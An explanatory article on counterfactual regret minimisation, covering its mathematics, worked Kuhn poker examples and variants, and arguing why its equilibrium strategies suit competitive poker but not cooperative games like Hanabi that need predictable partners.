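# Counterfactual regret minimisation: why it suits competitive poker and not cooperative games that need predictable partners

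## Hidden information, opponents and partners

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is an algorithm for finding strategies in games where the players cannot see everything. The program plays against itself many times and, at each decision point, shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. The amount by which an action would have done better is called its regret. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and applied it to two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The strongest poker programs since then have come from the same family of algorithms. They usually play at random to some degree, so with the same cards in the same spot, a program sometimes bets and sometimes does not.

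Cooperative games can hide information too. Teammates in a card game may each see cards that the others cannot, and they have to act on guesses about one another. Counterfactual regret minimisation copes well with hidden cards in poker, but the case against using it to produce teammates starts from a difference between opponents and partners, which two very small games illustrate.

### Matching pennies and the lever game

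In matching pennies, two players each have a penny and independently choose to show heads or tails. Player one keeps both coins if they match, and player two keeps both if they differ. The table gives player one's payoff first.

| | Player two: heads | Player two: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player one: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player one: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Any fixed choice in this game loses to an opponent who has worked it out. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009) likens the game to a penalty kick in football, where a kicker who always shoots left gives the goalkeeper a winning reply. A player can avoid this by showing heads with probability one half, because an opponent gains nothing from knowing that plan.

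In the lever game, described by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking. In the simplest version, both players receive 1 if they pick the same lever and nothing if they don't. They can only guess, so they average 0.1. Hu and colleagues then lowered the payoff of one lever to 0.9. The other nine are still indistinguishable, so two strangers who both try for the full point will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the right choice despite its lower payoff, because it is the only one that both players can single out.

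All this assumes that the levers have no labels. If they were numbered, people might tend to choose number 1 or number 7, and game theorists call such an option a focal point. Researchers who use lever games still control for this. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on a repeated version with equal payoffs, and randomly renumbers the levers for each player so that players cannot use the numbers to coordinate.

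### The terms, with these games as examples

Matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The lever game is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Shoham and Leyton-Brown put these two kinds of game at opposite ends of a spectrum. Their example of a common-payoff game is two drivers approaching each other in a country with no traffic rules, where left and right are equally good as long as both drivers choose the same one.

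An information set is the collection of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart when it must act. Suppose that in matching pennies player one puts a coin down first and covers it with a hand. Player two cannot see whether the coin shows heads or tails, so the two situations form one information set, and player two has to behave the same way in both.

A policy, usually called a strategy in game theory, is a rule giving the probability of each action at each information set. It is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1, as in "always show heads", and randomised otherwise.

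A best response is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the other players. If player one shows heads 60% of the time, player two's best response is to always show tails, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average profit of 0.2. In the lever game, the best response to a partner who always pulls the same lever is to pull that lever too.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose each side half the time, but the lever game has many. Both players pulling the same lever is an equilibrium for any of the ten levers, even the 0.9 one, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Both players choosing evenly at random among the nine better levers is also an equilibrium, because no lever does better against such a partner. They average only 0.11,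 so an equilibrium can be a poor result for the team.

Exploitability measures how much a policy loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent that does best against it. The value is what a player gets when both sides play optimally, which is zero in matching pennies. In that game, a policy of showing heads with probability *p* has an exploitability of |2*p* − 1| pennies, which is 0 at 50%, 0.2 at 60% and 1 if the player always shows heads. To find a policy's exploitability in a larger game, one holds the policy fixed and computes a best response to it. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) set out to speed up this calculation in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

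Exploitability is defined against an opponent who wants the player to lose. The same worst-case reasoning works badly in the lever game. A player who feared a hostile partner would spread its choices over all ten levers, slightly favouring the 0.9 one, and so guarantee an average of just under 0.1 whatever the partner did. Two players who both choose the 0.9 lever get about nine times as much.

In self-play, an agent plays with the copies it trained with, and in cross-play it plays with agents trained separately. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, note that self-play can be used for training or testing, whereas cross-play is only a test. When Hu and colleagues trained agents by self-play on the lever game, each pair settled on one of the nine better levers and scored 1.0, but agents from different training runs failed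 to coordinate when paired. Hu and colleagues call the task of cooperating well with a new partner, without any joint training, zero-shot coordination. In their version, the agents' designers may agree in advance on a training method but not on the resulting policies.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a more concrete example, in which robots on a collision course can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Self-play picks a side arbitrarily, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. Treutlein and colleagues point out that such arbitrary choices do no harm in two-player zero-sum games, where optimal policies are interchangeable, meaning that each does equally well against an optimal opponent.

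### Kuhn poker

Two card games, one between opponents and one between partners, can show how an action reveals what a player knows. Matching pennies and the lever game can't show this because their players have no private information.

Kuhn (1950), in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each of the two players antes one unit and draws a card, and the third card stays hidden. The players then take turns to pass or bet one more unit, so the betting can go only five ways.

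| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 |

In poker terms, passing when nobody has bet is a check, passing after a bet is a fold, and matching a bet is a call. With six possible deals, there are thirty possible plays of the game.

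A first player who holds the 2 knows the opponent has the 1 or the 3, but not which. Those two deals make up one information set. Each player has six information sets, one for each of the three cards at each of two points in the betting. Even in this small game, Kuhn counted 27 deterministic policies for the first player and 64 for the second.

The game is recognisably poker because a bet reveals information about the bettor's card. If the first player bet only with the 3, a second player holding the 2 would know to fold to every bet, and the 3 would never win more than the ante. If the first player sometimes bluffs by betting with the 1, the second player can no longer be sure that a bet means the 3. Kuhn's optimal policies include such bluffs. Poker players call a strategy balanced when it mixes strong and weak hands in each action so that the opponent gains nothing by adjusting.

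### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each player sees every hand but their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a benchmark for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*, and researchers still use it as one. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses it to test how well agents play with people.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each, or four when there are four or five players. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The team starts with eight information tokens and three lives, and on each turn a player does one of the following:

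- Give a hint, which costs a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token. This is possible only when the team has fewer than eight.
- Play a card. If it comes next in its colour it joins the stack, and completing a stack recovers a token. If it does not fit, the team loses the card and a life.

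After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and every player has taken one last turn. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all its lives. Much of the early research instead counted the cards played before the team lost its last life, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. *The Convention Gap* (2026) calls the score with the zero rule the "strict" score.

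Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the eight it starts with, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, even though one hint can cover several cards. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Suppose a teammate holds a red 1, which would start the red stack, and a yellow 1, which is useless because another yellow 1 has already been played. Pointing out the 1s would leave the teammate unsure which to play. Pointing out the red card would not reveal its rank, but the teammate could infer that it is playable, because nobody would otherwise use a token on it. Bard and colleagues observe that human beginners make inferences like this in their first game.

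The inference works only if both players read the hint the same way. Another team might use a colour hint to mean "keep this card safe", which could also work if everyone on the team knew it. A convention is a shared, partly arbitrary rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect.

In both Hanabi and poker, as Bard and colleagues explain, a player cannot judge what to do at one information set in isolation, because the meaning of an action depends on all the other situations in which the player would have done the same thing. A red hint in Hanabi is informative if the hinter would have withheld it for an unplayable card, whereas a bet in Kuhn poker is uninformative if the bettor makes it with weak cards as well as strong ones. A poker player wants opponents to learn as little as possible from an action, while a Hanabi player wants partners to learn a great deal.

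### Three claims to test

A player is predictable, roughly, if a partner who has never trained with it can correctly anticipate what it will do. A deterministic player can still be unpredictable in this sense. For example, an agent that always pulls the seventh of nine identical levers is fully deterministic, but a new partner would have no reason to expect that choice.

The argument that CFR suits poker and does not suit cooperation with unfamiliar partners contains three claims, and they could be true or false separately:

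1. Randomising protects a player against opponents.
2. Randomising does not help partners.
3. CFR delivers the protection against opponents and cannot deliver what partners need.

The claim about opponents is well supported in matching pennies. How far it extends beyond that game is less clear, because the definition of exploitability above requires a two-player zero-sum game, and many poker games have more than two players.

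Giving up randomisation does not always help a player coordinate with a partner. Suppose a stranger picks at random among the nine better levers, with equal probability. A player who does the same will match the stranger one time in nine, and so will a player who always picks the same one of the nine. To match more often, the two players would need a shared way of choosing.

Only the part of the claim about CFR that concerns competitive poker has a proof behind it. Zinkevich and colleagues rely on a theorem about average overall regret, which is how much more per round a player would have earned with the best single policy in hindsight. If this regret is below some small number ε for both players in a zero-sum game, their average policies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. The theorem covers only zero-sum games, but an algorithm can work well where no theorem covers it, so the claim that CFR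 cannot suit cooperative games needs a separate argument or an experiment. That evidence would also have to show that the problem is specific to CFR. The agents that failed at the lever game had trained by following the gradient of their joint reward, not by minimising counterfactual regret, so the problem may lie with self-play in general.

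## How counterfactual regret minimisation works

Counterfactual regret minimisation breaks the problem of finding a policy for a whole game into many smaller problems. At each information set, it runs a simple learning rule called regret matching, which is easiest to understand in a game with a single decision.

### Regret matching

Suppose two players play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. After each round, a player's regret for an action is the payoff that action would have earned against the opponent's move, minus the payoff the player actually got. A player using regret matching adds up each action's regret over all rounds so far, then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the usual rule is to choose all actions with equal probability.

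The first two rounds in this table come from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), and the third continues its example. Each set of three numbers is for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Regrets from this round | Totals so far | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
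| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | paper | rock | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

In round one the player loses with rock. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more, so their regrets are 1 and 2. In round three the player wins with paper, so rock and scissors get negative regrets that cancel their earlier totals. The next policy is to play paper with probability 1.

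These regrets depend partly on luck, because the player draws its action at random. CFR removes that luck by comparing each action with the expected payoff of the policy:

r(a) = u(a) − Σ σ(b) · u(b)

Here u(a) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's current play, σ(b) is the probability that the policy gives to action b, and the sum runs over all actions.

Regret matching limits regret measured this way, whatever the opponent does. If payoffs vary by at most L and there are |A| actions, no action's total regret after T rounds can exceed L√(|A|T), so the average per round is at most L√|A|/√T. In rock-paper-scissors, L is 2 and |A| is 3, so after 10,000 rounds, always playing the same action would have earned at most about 0.035 more per round than the player did.

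Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, give a short proof of a regret bound for a close relative of regret matching, and the same argument works here. It bounds the sum of the squares of the positive regret totals. In any round, the regrets average to zero when weighted by the policy, and the policy is proportional to the positive totals. The products of the new regrets and the old positive totals therefore sum to zero, and the sum of squares grows by at most |A|L² per round. After T rounds it is at most |A|L²T, so no single total can exceed L√(|A|T). The idea goes back to a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell about steering a vector of average payoffs into a target region. As *Conic Blackwell Algorithm* (2021) explains, the target for regret matching is the region where no action has positive regret.

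### Counterfactual value

CFR keeps regret totals for each action at each information set. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets with two actions each, so 24 totals are enough. One could also apply regret matching to the whole game by treating each deterministic policy as a single action, but even Kuhn poker has dozens of these policies for each player, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the game.

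This works only if each action at each information set has its own payoff and the regrets at separate information sets add up to something meaningful for the whole game. The right payoff is the counterfactual value.

The definition of counterfactual regret uses reach probabilities. A history h is a full record of what has happened so far, including the deal. Its reach probability π(h) is the product of the probabilities of every event in it. For player i, this equals πᵢ(h), the contribution of the player's own actions, times π₋ᵢ(h), the contribution of chance and everyone else's actions. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker choose evenly at random. The first player gets the 2, the second gets the 3, the first passes and the second bets. This history has probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24. For the first player, πᵢ(h) is 1/2 and π₋ᵢ(h) is 1/12.

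The counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a), summed over all histories h in I

where u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff if play has reached h, the player takes action a, and everyone then follows the current policies. The value of the information set under the current policy is the average of these values, weighted by the policy:

v(I) = Σ σ(I, a) · v(I, a), summed over all actions a

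The counterfactual regret of an action is the difference:

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I)

CFR adds r(I, a) to a running total R(I, a) on every iteration and applies regret matching to the totals at each information set.

Counterfactual regret is related to the "advantage" of an action in reinforcement learning, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average at that point. According to *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), counterfactual regret is the advantage multiplied by the probability that the other players and chance bring the game to that information set.

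The weight π₋ᵢ(h) includes the other players' probabilities for two reasons. Within an information set, including them gives the right odds on the hidden cards. If the opponent bets more often with the 3 than with the 1, a player facing a bet should give more weight to histories in which the opponent holds the 3. Across information sets, including them makes mistakes count for more in situations that the other players and chance produce often.

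The weight excludes the player's own probability because the player controls it. Suppose the first player currently always opens with a bet. If the weight included its own probability, every regret at its later decisions after a pass would be zero, and its policy there would never improve. Passing might then look bad only because the player handles the rest of the hand badly. The regret is called "counterfactual" because it is calculated as if the player had deliberately steered towards the decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the benefit as non-zero updates even at rarely visited information sets, although sets that the opponent never allows the player to reach still get zero updates.

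### One iteration in Kuhn poker

In one information set, the first player holds the 2, has passed and now faces a bet. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 if the opponent has the 1 and loses 2 if the opponent has the 3. On the first iteration all regret totals are zero, so at every information set the players choose each action with equal probability.

| | Opponent holds the 1 | Opponent holds the 3 | Counterfactual value |
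|---|---|---|---|
| Others' reach probability | 1/12 | 1/12 | |
| Payoff for folding | −1 | −1 | −1/6 |
| Payoff for calling | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The current policy folds half the time and calls half the time, so its value is −1/12. The regret for calling is 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/6 − (−1/12) = −1/12. Only calling has a positive total regret, so on the next iteration the player always calls at this information set.

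The algorithm does the same calculation at the other eleven information sets. At the opening decision with the 2, betting has a counterfactual value of 1/6 and passing has −1/12, so the first player's next policy is to always bet with the 2. Betting also has the higher value with the 1 and the 3, so in the second iteration the first player opens with a bet on every hand. The second player now bets after every pass, including as a bluff with the 1.

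On the second iteration the first player therefore never passes, so it cannot reach the information set in the table. The algorithm still updates the regrets there. The second player now always bets after a pass, so the others' reach probability rises to 1/6 for each card. Folding is worth −1/3 and calling is worth 0. The current policy always calls, so the new regrets are −1/3 for folding and 0 for calling. The totals become −5/12 and 1/12, so the policy continues to call.

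The second player's decisions after a pass do not change on this iteration. The first player never passes, so the weight there is zero.

### The decomposition theorem and the regret bound

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that these local calculations control regret in the whole game. A player's immediate counterfactual regret at an information set is the highest total regret of any action there, divided by the number of iterations T. Under their theorem, the player's average overall regret is at most the sum of these values across all of the player's information sets, with negative values counted as zero.

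The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At a player's last decision, the most the player could have gained by acting differently is the immediate regret at that decision. One decision earlier, the most the player could have gained by changing that action and everything after it is bounded by the immediate regret at that decision plus the positive gains available at the decisions that can follow. Repeating this step back to the start of the game gives the theorem.

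The proof requires perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets its own past actions or what it knew when it took them. Only one sequence of the player's own decisions can then lead to each of its information sets. These sets therefore form a tree, and the backward argument counts each of them once. The player's own factor πᵢ(h) is also the same for every history in an information set, so leaving it out does not distort the histories' relative weights. Without perfect recall, different sequences of the player's decisions could lead to the same information set, and both properties can fail.

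This matters in practice because full-size poker is so large that programmers often merge similar situations to save memory, which can make the program forget earlier cards. Gibson (2014), in *Regret Minimization in Games*, gives examples of games without perfect recall in which CFR does not minimise regret, and proves conditions under which it still does. Yet poker programs that forget some information often beat programs of the same size with perfect recall, because they can use the saved memory to make finer distinctions elsewhere.

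Combining the theorem with the guarantee for regret matching bounds a player's average overall regret by

Δ · |Iᵢ| · √|Aᵢ| / √T

where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, |Iᵢ| is its number of information sets and |Aᵢ| is the largest number of actions at any of them. To halve the bound, the program needs four times as many iterations. In Kuhn poker payoffs run from −2 to 2 and each player has six information sets with two actions, so the bound is about 33.9/√T. Guaranteeing an average regret below 0.01 would take about 11.5 million iterations.

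Zinkevich and colleagues tighten the bound for poker. The probabilities of a player's possible hands add up to one, so the bound depends on the number of betting sequences, not the number of hands. The first player in Kuhn poker acts at two points in the betting, which lowers the bound to about 11.3/√T, or 1.3 million iterations for the same guarantee. This is still a worst case, and real runs usually converge much faster.

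The decomposition and the bound do not assume that one player's gain is the other's loss, so they also hold in cooperative games. How useful low regret is in those games is a separate question.

### Why the output is an average

CFR returns the average of its policies over all iterations. Neller and Lanctot call this the most often misunderstood point about the algorithm. The Kuhn poker example suggests why the latest policy is a poor choice. After one iteration, the first player bets every hand, whereas an optimal first player always opens with a pass when holding the 2. Later policies keep swinging as each player reacts to the other. Regret compares payoffs summed over all iterations, so it can be low even when the last policy is poor. In two-player zero-sum games, low regret implies that the players' average policies are close to equilibrium.

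The average weights each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching the information set:

average σ(I, a) = Σ πᵢ(I) · σ(I, a) / Σ πᵢ(I), with both sums over iterations

This matches a player who picks one iteration at random before the game and follows its policies throughout. If the player reaches a particular decision, they are probably following an iteration whose policies often lead there.

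Two iterations of Kuhn poker show how the weighting affects the average policy. At the opening decision with the 2, the first player bet half the time on the first iteration and always on the second. The player takes no action before this decision, so both iterations count equally and the average is to bet 75% of the time. When facing a bet after passing with the 2, the player's policy was to call half the time on the first iteration and always on the second. The player never passed with the 2 on the second iteration, so that iteration has zero weight and the correct average is to call 50% of the time. A plain average would give 75%.

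In some versions of CFR, the latest policy can still be good. Tammelin and colleagues report that the original algorithm's latest policy does not converge in theory or in practice. In Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game made for research, the latest policy of their faster version, CFR+, approached equilibrium faster than the original algorithm's average. They used the latest policy as the final solution for Cepheus, their program for two-player limit Texas hold'em. However, the latest policy is not generally guaranteed to converge, and Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, note that the update rule in CFR+ can cycle while its averages converge.

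### The algorithm in full

The procedure below visits every history in the game once for each player. `own` and `others` are the two factors of the reach probability. `regret` and `policy_sum` start at zero, and `current` starts with equal probabilities everywhere.

```
walk(h, i, own, others):
    if the game is over at h:
        return player i's payoff
    if chance acts at h:
        return sum over outcomes c of
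            prob(c) * walk(h + c, i, own, others * prob(c))

    I = the information set containing h
    p = current[I]
    if another player acts at h:
        return sum over actions a of
            p[a] * walk(h + a, i, own, others * p[a])

    for each action a:
        value[a] = walk(h + a, i, own * p[a], others)
    average_value = sum over a of p[a] * value[a]
    for each action a:
        regret[I][a]     += others * (value[a] - average_value)
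        policy_sum[I][a] += own * p[a]
    return average_value

repeat T times:
    for each player i:
        walk(start of game, i, 1, 1)
    for each information set I:
        current[I] = regret_matching(regret[I])

output, for each I: policy_sum[I] divided by its sum
```

The code adds to `policy_sum` once for each history in an information set, so every entry is too large by the same factor. The final division cancels this factor. If the player's own policies never reach an information set, its sum is zero, and the program can output any policy there.

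### The main variants

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) divides CFR into three replaceable parts: how it accumulates regrets, how it turns them into a policy, and how it averages the policies. Many variants alter one or more of these. Others change how much of the game each iteration covers, or how the program stores its results.

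| Variant | Main change |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo CFR | Each iteration covers a random sample of the game |
| CFR+ | Negative totals go back to zero, players update in turn, and later policies count for more |
| Discounted CFR | Old regrets shrink over time |
| Predictive CFR+ | The policy also reflects a guess about the next regret |
| Deep CFR | Neural networks replace the tables |

#### Sampling

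Visiting every state of a large game on each iteration is slow. Zinkevich and colleagues already used a shortcut, now known as chance sampling, which deals one set of cards per iteration and updates only the information sets that are possible with those cards. Their largest simplified version of Texas hold'em had 1.65 trillion game states, but each iteration visited only 18,496 of them, so a single processor core could complete about 750 iterations per second. Sampling makes each iteration less informative, but in their analysis the time saved per iteration far outweighs the extra iterations needed.

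Chance sampling helps less when most of the branching comes from the players' decisions. Gibson found it quite slow in three-player Texas hold'em. External sampling also draws a single action at each opponent's decision, while still trying all of the updating player's actions. The regrets are noisy but correct on average. Researchers are still working on better ways to draw the samples, as in *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026).

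Trying every action still takes more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning, which can learn from one path through a game at a time. *Easy as ABCs* (D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the extra exploration is necessary only where the value of an action keeps shifting because other players are learning. Its algorithm tests for such shifts, using a full CFR-style update where it finds them and a single-path update elsewhere.

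#### CFR+ and alternating updates

CFR+ replaces regret matching with regret matching+, which resets a total to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = max(old total + new regret, 0)

Suppose an action has done badly for a long time and has a total regret of −100, then becomes the best choice and gains 1 regret per iteration. Regret matching does not play it for another hundred iterations, while regret matching+ starts to play it after one because it has kept the action's total at zero.

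CFR+ also gives iteration t a weight of t in the average, uses no sampling, and updates the players alternately, so that the second player responds to the policy the first has just computed. Tammelin and colleagues proved that the worst-case error of CFR+ shrinks at least as fast with the number of iterations as that of CFR. In their tests on random two-player games with 1,000 actions each, CFR+ reached an exploitability of 0.001 in 83 iterations, compared with 510 for CFR. It reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, which CFR did not reach within 10,000.

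Alternating updates account for much of the speed of modern versions, often making them ten to a hundred times faster, though Li and Huang describe the effect as largely unexplained. Keeping information about the opponent's new policy in the algorithm's running totals seems to matter. Li and Huang tested a popular explanation, that seeing this policy works like an accurate prediction of the opponent's next move. On a family of small games, they gave the same information to a predictive algorithm, which used it for one round and then discarded it. The alternating algorithm, which adds the information to its totals, ended up between 5 and 154 times closer to equilibrium.

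#### Discounting and prediction

Regrets from early iterations reflect play against poor opponents and can slow the algorithm for a long time. Discounted CFR multiplies the accumulated regrets by a factor below one at each iteration, and it can shrink positive and negative totals at different rates. Regret matching, which keeps negative totals in full, and regret matching+, which discards them, are both special cases.

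Predictive CFR+ adds an estimate of the next regret to the totals before choosing a policy, usually by assuming that the next regret will resemble the last. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) reports that it performs best on most benchmarks, but that its error shrinks only as 1/√T on some games.

Other methods for solving games had long guaranteed that the error shrinks as 1/T, so that halving it takes only twice as many iterations. In *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Farina, Brown and colleagues (2019) presented the first version of CFR with a better guarantee than 1/√T. Its error is guaranteed to shrink as 1/T^(3/4), but in practice it was still slower than the best existing variants. Zhang and colleagues then reached 1/T with a method that matches Predictive CFR+ in experiments.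 For games with several decisions in a row, their proof requires an equilibrium in which each player has some chance of playing its way to each of its decision points. No algorithm was best on all of their test games.

#### Neural networks

Storing two numbers for every action becomes impractical in very large games. Tammelin and colleagues estimated that two-player limit Texas hold'em would need 262 tebibytes without compression. Deep CFR, introduced in 2019, trains neural networks to estimate these numbers from a description of the situation, so experience in one situation carries over to similar ones. However, the estimates are only approximate. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* adds discounting and prediction to this approach.

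#### Variants found by AI

Li, Schultz and colleagues modified CFR+ using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. They scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games. They tested the resulting algorithm on 18 games, including those four. It had lower exploitability than all the human-designed algorithms on 15 of the 18.

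The evolved code was complicated, so they removed its parts one at a time and found three that mattered on new games. The most important was a rule to leave the first 500 iterations out of the average. Without it, exploitability on new games was typically about a hundred times higher. The others were a form of prediction and a very uneven discount, which at iteration 100 keeps 99.9% of a positive total but only 39% of a negative one.

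WOP-CFR, a simplified algorithm with just these three parts, did slightly better than the original on the new games. It has no proof of convergence, and the tests covered only games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. The 500-iteration rule may also partly reflect the test setup, since 500 is exactly half of the 1,000 iterations each version ran. Li and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work.

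### Where the randomness comes from

None of these updates rewards randomness as such. The regret formula contains only payoffs and reach probabilities, with no bonus for unpredictability.

Neller and Lanctot's tutorial includes a program that uses regret matching to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a fixed strategy of 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. Against this opponent, paper earns an average of 0.1 per round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.1, so the program's average policy approaches always playing paper. If the opponent also uses regret matching, both players' average policies approach one third for each action, because the opponent's reactions keep changing which action is best.

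Even in poker, CFR settles on deterministic play where one action is always better. In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds the 1 and faces a bet loses 1 by folding and 2 by calling. After the first iteration, only folding has positive total regret. Calling always loses more, so its total never becomes positive and the policy folds every time from then on.

The even split when no total is positive is only a convention, and Zhang and colleagues' description of regret matching allows any policy in that case. Some other learning rules do build in randomness. One is Hedge, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as arguably the most popular regret-minimising algorithm. It gives each action a probability proportional to an exponential function of its regret, so every action keeps some chance of being chosen, whereas regret matching drops an action once its total is no longer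 positive.

Regret matching+ can be used without an opponent. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, proved that it can serve as a general method for maximising a smooth function of one or more probability distributions. It finds points where no small change would noticeably improve the result, and these points can be deterministic.

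## Why a randomised strategy is safe against one opponent

CFR does not reward randomness, yet in poker it produces policies that are partly random and very hard to beat. The argument for playing these policies in a two-player zero-sum game has four premises:

1. CFR brings both players' average regret close to zero. The regret bound guarantees this in any finite game with perfect recall.
2. If both players have low average regret, their average policies are close to a Nash equilibrium. This is a theorem about two-player zero-sum games.
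3. An equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game on average, whoever the opponent is. This is also a theorem about two-player zero-sum games.
4. Against an unknown opponent, that guarantee is worth having. This is a judgement about what the player wants, and it is the easiest premise to dispute.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses policy x and the second uses policy y. The second player's payoff is −u(x, y). After a run of CFR, let m be the first player's average payoff over all iterations, let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average policies, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be their average regrets.

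By the definition of regret, no single policy would have earned the first player more than m + ε₁ per iteration against the policies that the second player actually used. Facing each of those policies in turn gives the same average payoff as facing their average, ȳ. Therefore

u(x, ȳ) ≤ m + ε₁ for every policy x.

The second player's regret works the same way. No single policy would have held the first player's average payoff below m − ε₂, so

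u(x̄, y) ≥ m − ε₂ for every policy y.

Suppose both players use their average policies. The second inequality shows that the first player earns at least m − ε₂. The first inequality shows that it could earn at most m + ε₁ by switching to another policy, so switching gains at most ε₁ + ε₂. The same reasoning applies to the second player, which completes the proof.

*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) credits Freund and Schapire (1999) with this version of the result, in which the error is the sum of the two average regrets. If both regrets are below ε, their sum is below 2ε, the error in the theorem that Zinkevich and colleagues used.

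In games with several decisions in a row, playing against each policy in turn gives, on average, the same payoff as playing against their average only if that average is the reach-weighted one that CFR computes. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (2021) includes a proof, which relies on payoffs being linear in the products of a player's action probabilities.

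The proof also requires the game to be zero-sum. The second player's regret is measured in its own payoff, so it gives a lower bound on the first player's payoff only because one player's gain is the other's loss.

In other games, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. Suppose two drivers both kept left in half of their past encounters and both kept right in the other half. Neither would have done better by always keeping to one side, so neither has any regret. But each driver's average policy is to choose each side half the time, and if they do that independently, they will crash in half of their encounters.

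Having the players act independently does not cause this damage in a two-player zero-sum game. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) shows that if no player could gain more than ε by committing to a strategy in advance, acting independently changes the players' payoffs by at most ε.

### Three properties of an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a property of a pair of policies, but a player controls only one of them. In *Zero Sum Games*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) give short proofs of three further results that explain why one half of an equilibrium is still worth playing against an unknown opponent.

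**An equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game.** Suppose strategies x and y form an equilibrium in which the first player earns v on average. The second player cannot gain by abandoning y, and its gains are the first player's losses, so no opponent can push the first player's average payoff below v if the first player plays x. By the same argument, y prevents the first player from averaging more than v. The first player can therefore guarantee v and the second −v, but neither can guarantee more, which is why v is called the value of the game. A player can still lose any particular hand.

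**All equilibria have the same value.** Let x′ and y′ be another equilibrium, worth v′ to the first player. Since x′ is a best response to y′, it earns at least as much against y′ as x would. Policy x earns at least v against any opponent, so v′ is at least v. The same argument with the two equilibria swapped shows that v is at least v′, so the two values are equal.

**Policies from different equilibria can be paired.** Suppose the first player uses x from one equilibrium and the second uses y′ from another. Policy x guarantees the first player at least the game's value, v, and y′ concedes at most v, so the first player earns exactly v. Neither player can do better by switching policy alone, so x and y′ also form an equilibrium.

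Two programmers can thus solve the same zero-sum game separately, reach different equilibria and still play each other without either being worse off. In the drivers' game, by contrast, one driver might follow the equilibrium in which both keep left while the other follows the one in which both keep right. *Strictly Competitive Games* calls this a coordination problem and proves that it cannot arise in zero-sum games.

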